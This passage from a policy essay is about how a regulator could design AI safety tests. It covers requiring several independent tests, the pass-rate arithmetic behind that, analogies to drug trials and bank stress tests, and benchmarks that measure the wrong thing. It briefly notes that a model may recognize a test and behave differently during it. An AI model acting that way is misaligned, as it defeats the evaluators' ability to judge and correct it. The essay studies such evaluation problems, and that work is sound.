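First Proof has kept the same basic approach for three rounds with new problems each time, which is some evidence that a method can remain useful after its questions are replaced. But it depends on a panel of experts to grade the answers, so an agency that tested dozens of models a year would need cheaper grading or a much larger pool of experts.

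### Requiring several independent tests

When a developer has to pass several tests, a fault in one matters less. The agency can also suspend a leaked test while the others stay in force, which reduces the risk of a gap in testing.

Requiring a model to pass several tests helps more when the tests are more independent. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. It will pass all three only 0.8% of the time if the tests have unrelated weaknesses, but it may pass all three 20% of the time if they share the same weakness. Requiring more tests also makes safe models more likely to fail. One with a 95% chance of passing each of three independent tests will pass all three only about 86% of the time.

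Three sets of multiple-choice questions on the same topic would therefore add little. A better combination might be, in order of increasing cost, a question set, an attempt by outside experts to get around the model's safeguards, and a study of whether novices do better with the model's help.

For dementia drugs, the FDA's advisers similarly paired the ADAS-Cog, a cognitive test, with a clinician's overall impression. Adding the second measure did not speed up the ADAS-Cog's replacement, since companies were still using the test decades later.

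Michael Barr's criticism of the new stress test adds another reason for variety. He expects banks to put less effort into their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models, which could produce what he calls a "model monoculture" with the same blind spots everywhere. AI developers might similarly cut back their own safety research if only one official test counted.

### Failures that remain

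None of these designs can fix a test that never measured the right thing. New questions of the same kind will have the same defect, and carefully linking the new pass mark to the old one will preserve it. In the sodium fluoride trials, newer scanners and fresh readings would still have shown denser bones, even though patients continued to have fractures.

This may be a common problem for AI safety tests. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (81%) test only for risks their designers defined in advance. Only two look for entirely unforeseen risks, and only 72 clearly state which risks they cover. Many use a convenient proxy for harm, such as a refusal rate, and Yu and colleagues caution that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. An agency that picked three of these benchmarks could easily choose three that miss the same danger.

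New questions also don't help if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently during it, because they can look as much like a test as the old ones. Even with a trigger for replacement, officials can extend the deadline or choose a weak successor, especially if the companies they regulate prefer the old test.

Requalification gives an agency its best chance to find a test that was invalid from the start, but only if the sponsor has to bring new evidence that scores track harm outside the test. Checking that the items are still secret and that scores still vary would not be enough. The evidence could come from a study in which novices attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task using different models. Such studies are slow and expensive, so they are the part of a renewal that a busy agency would be most tempted to skip.
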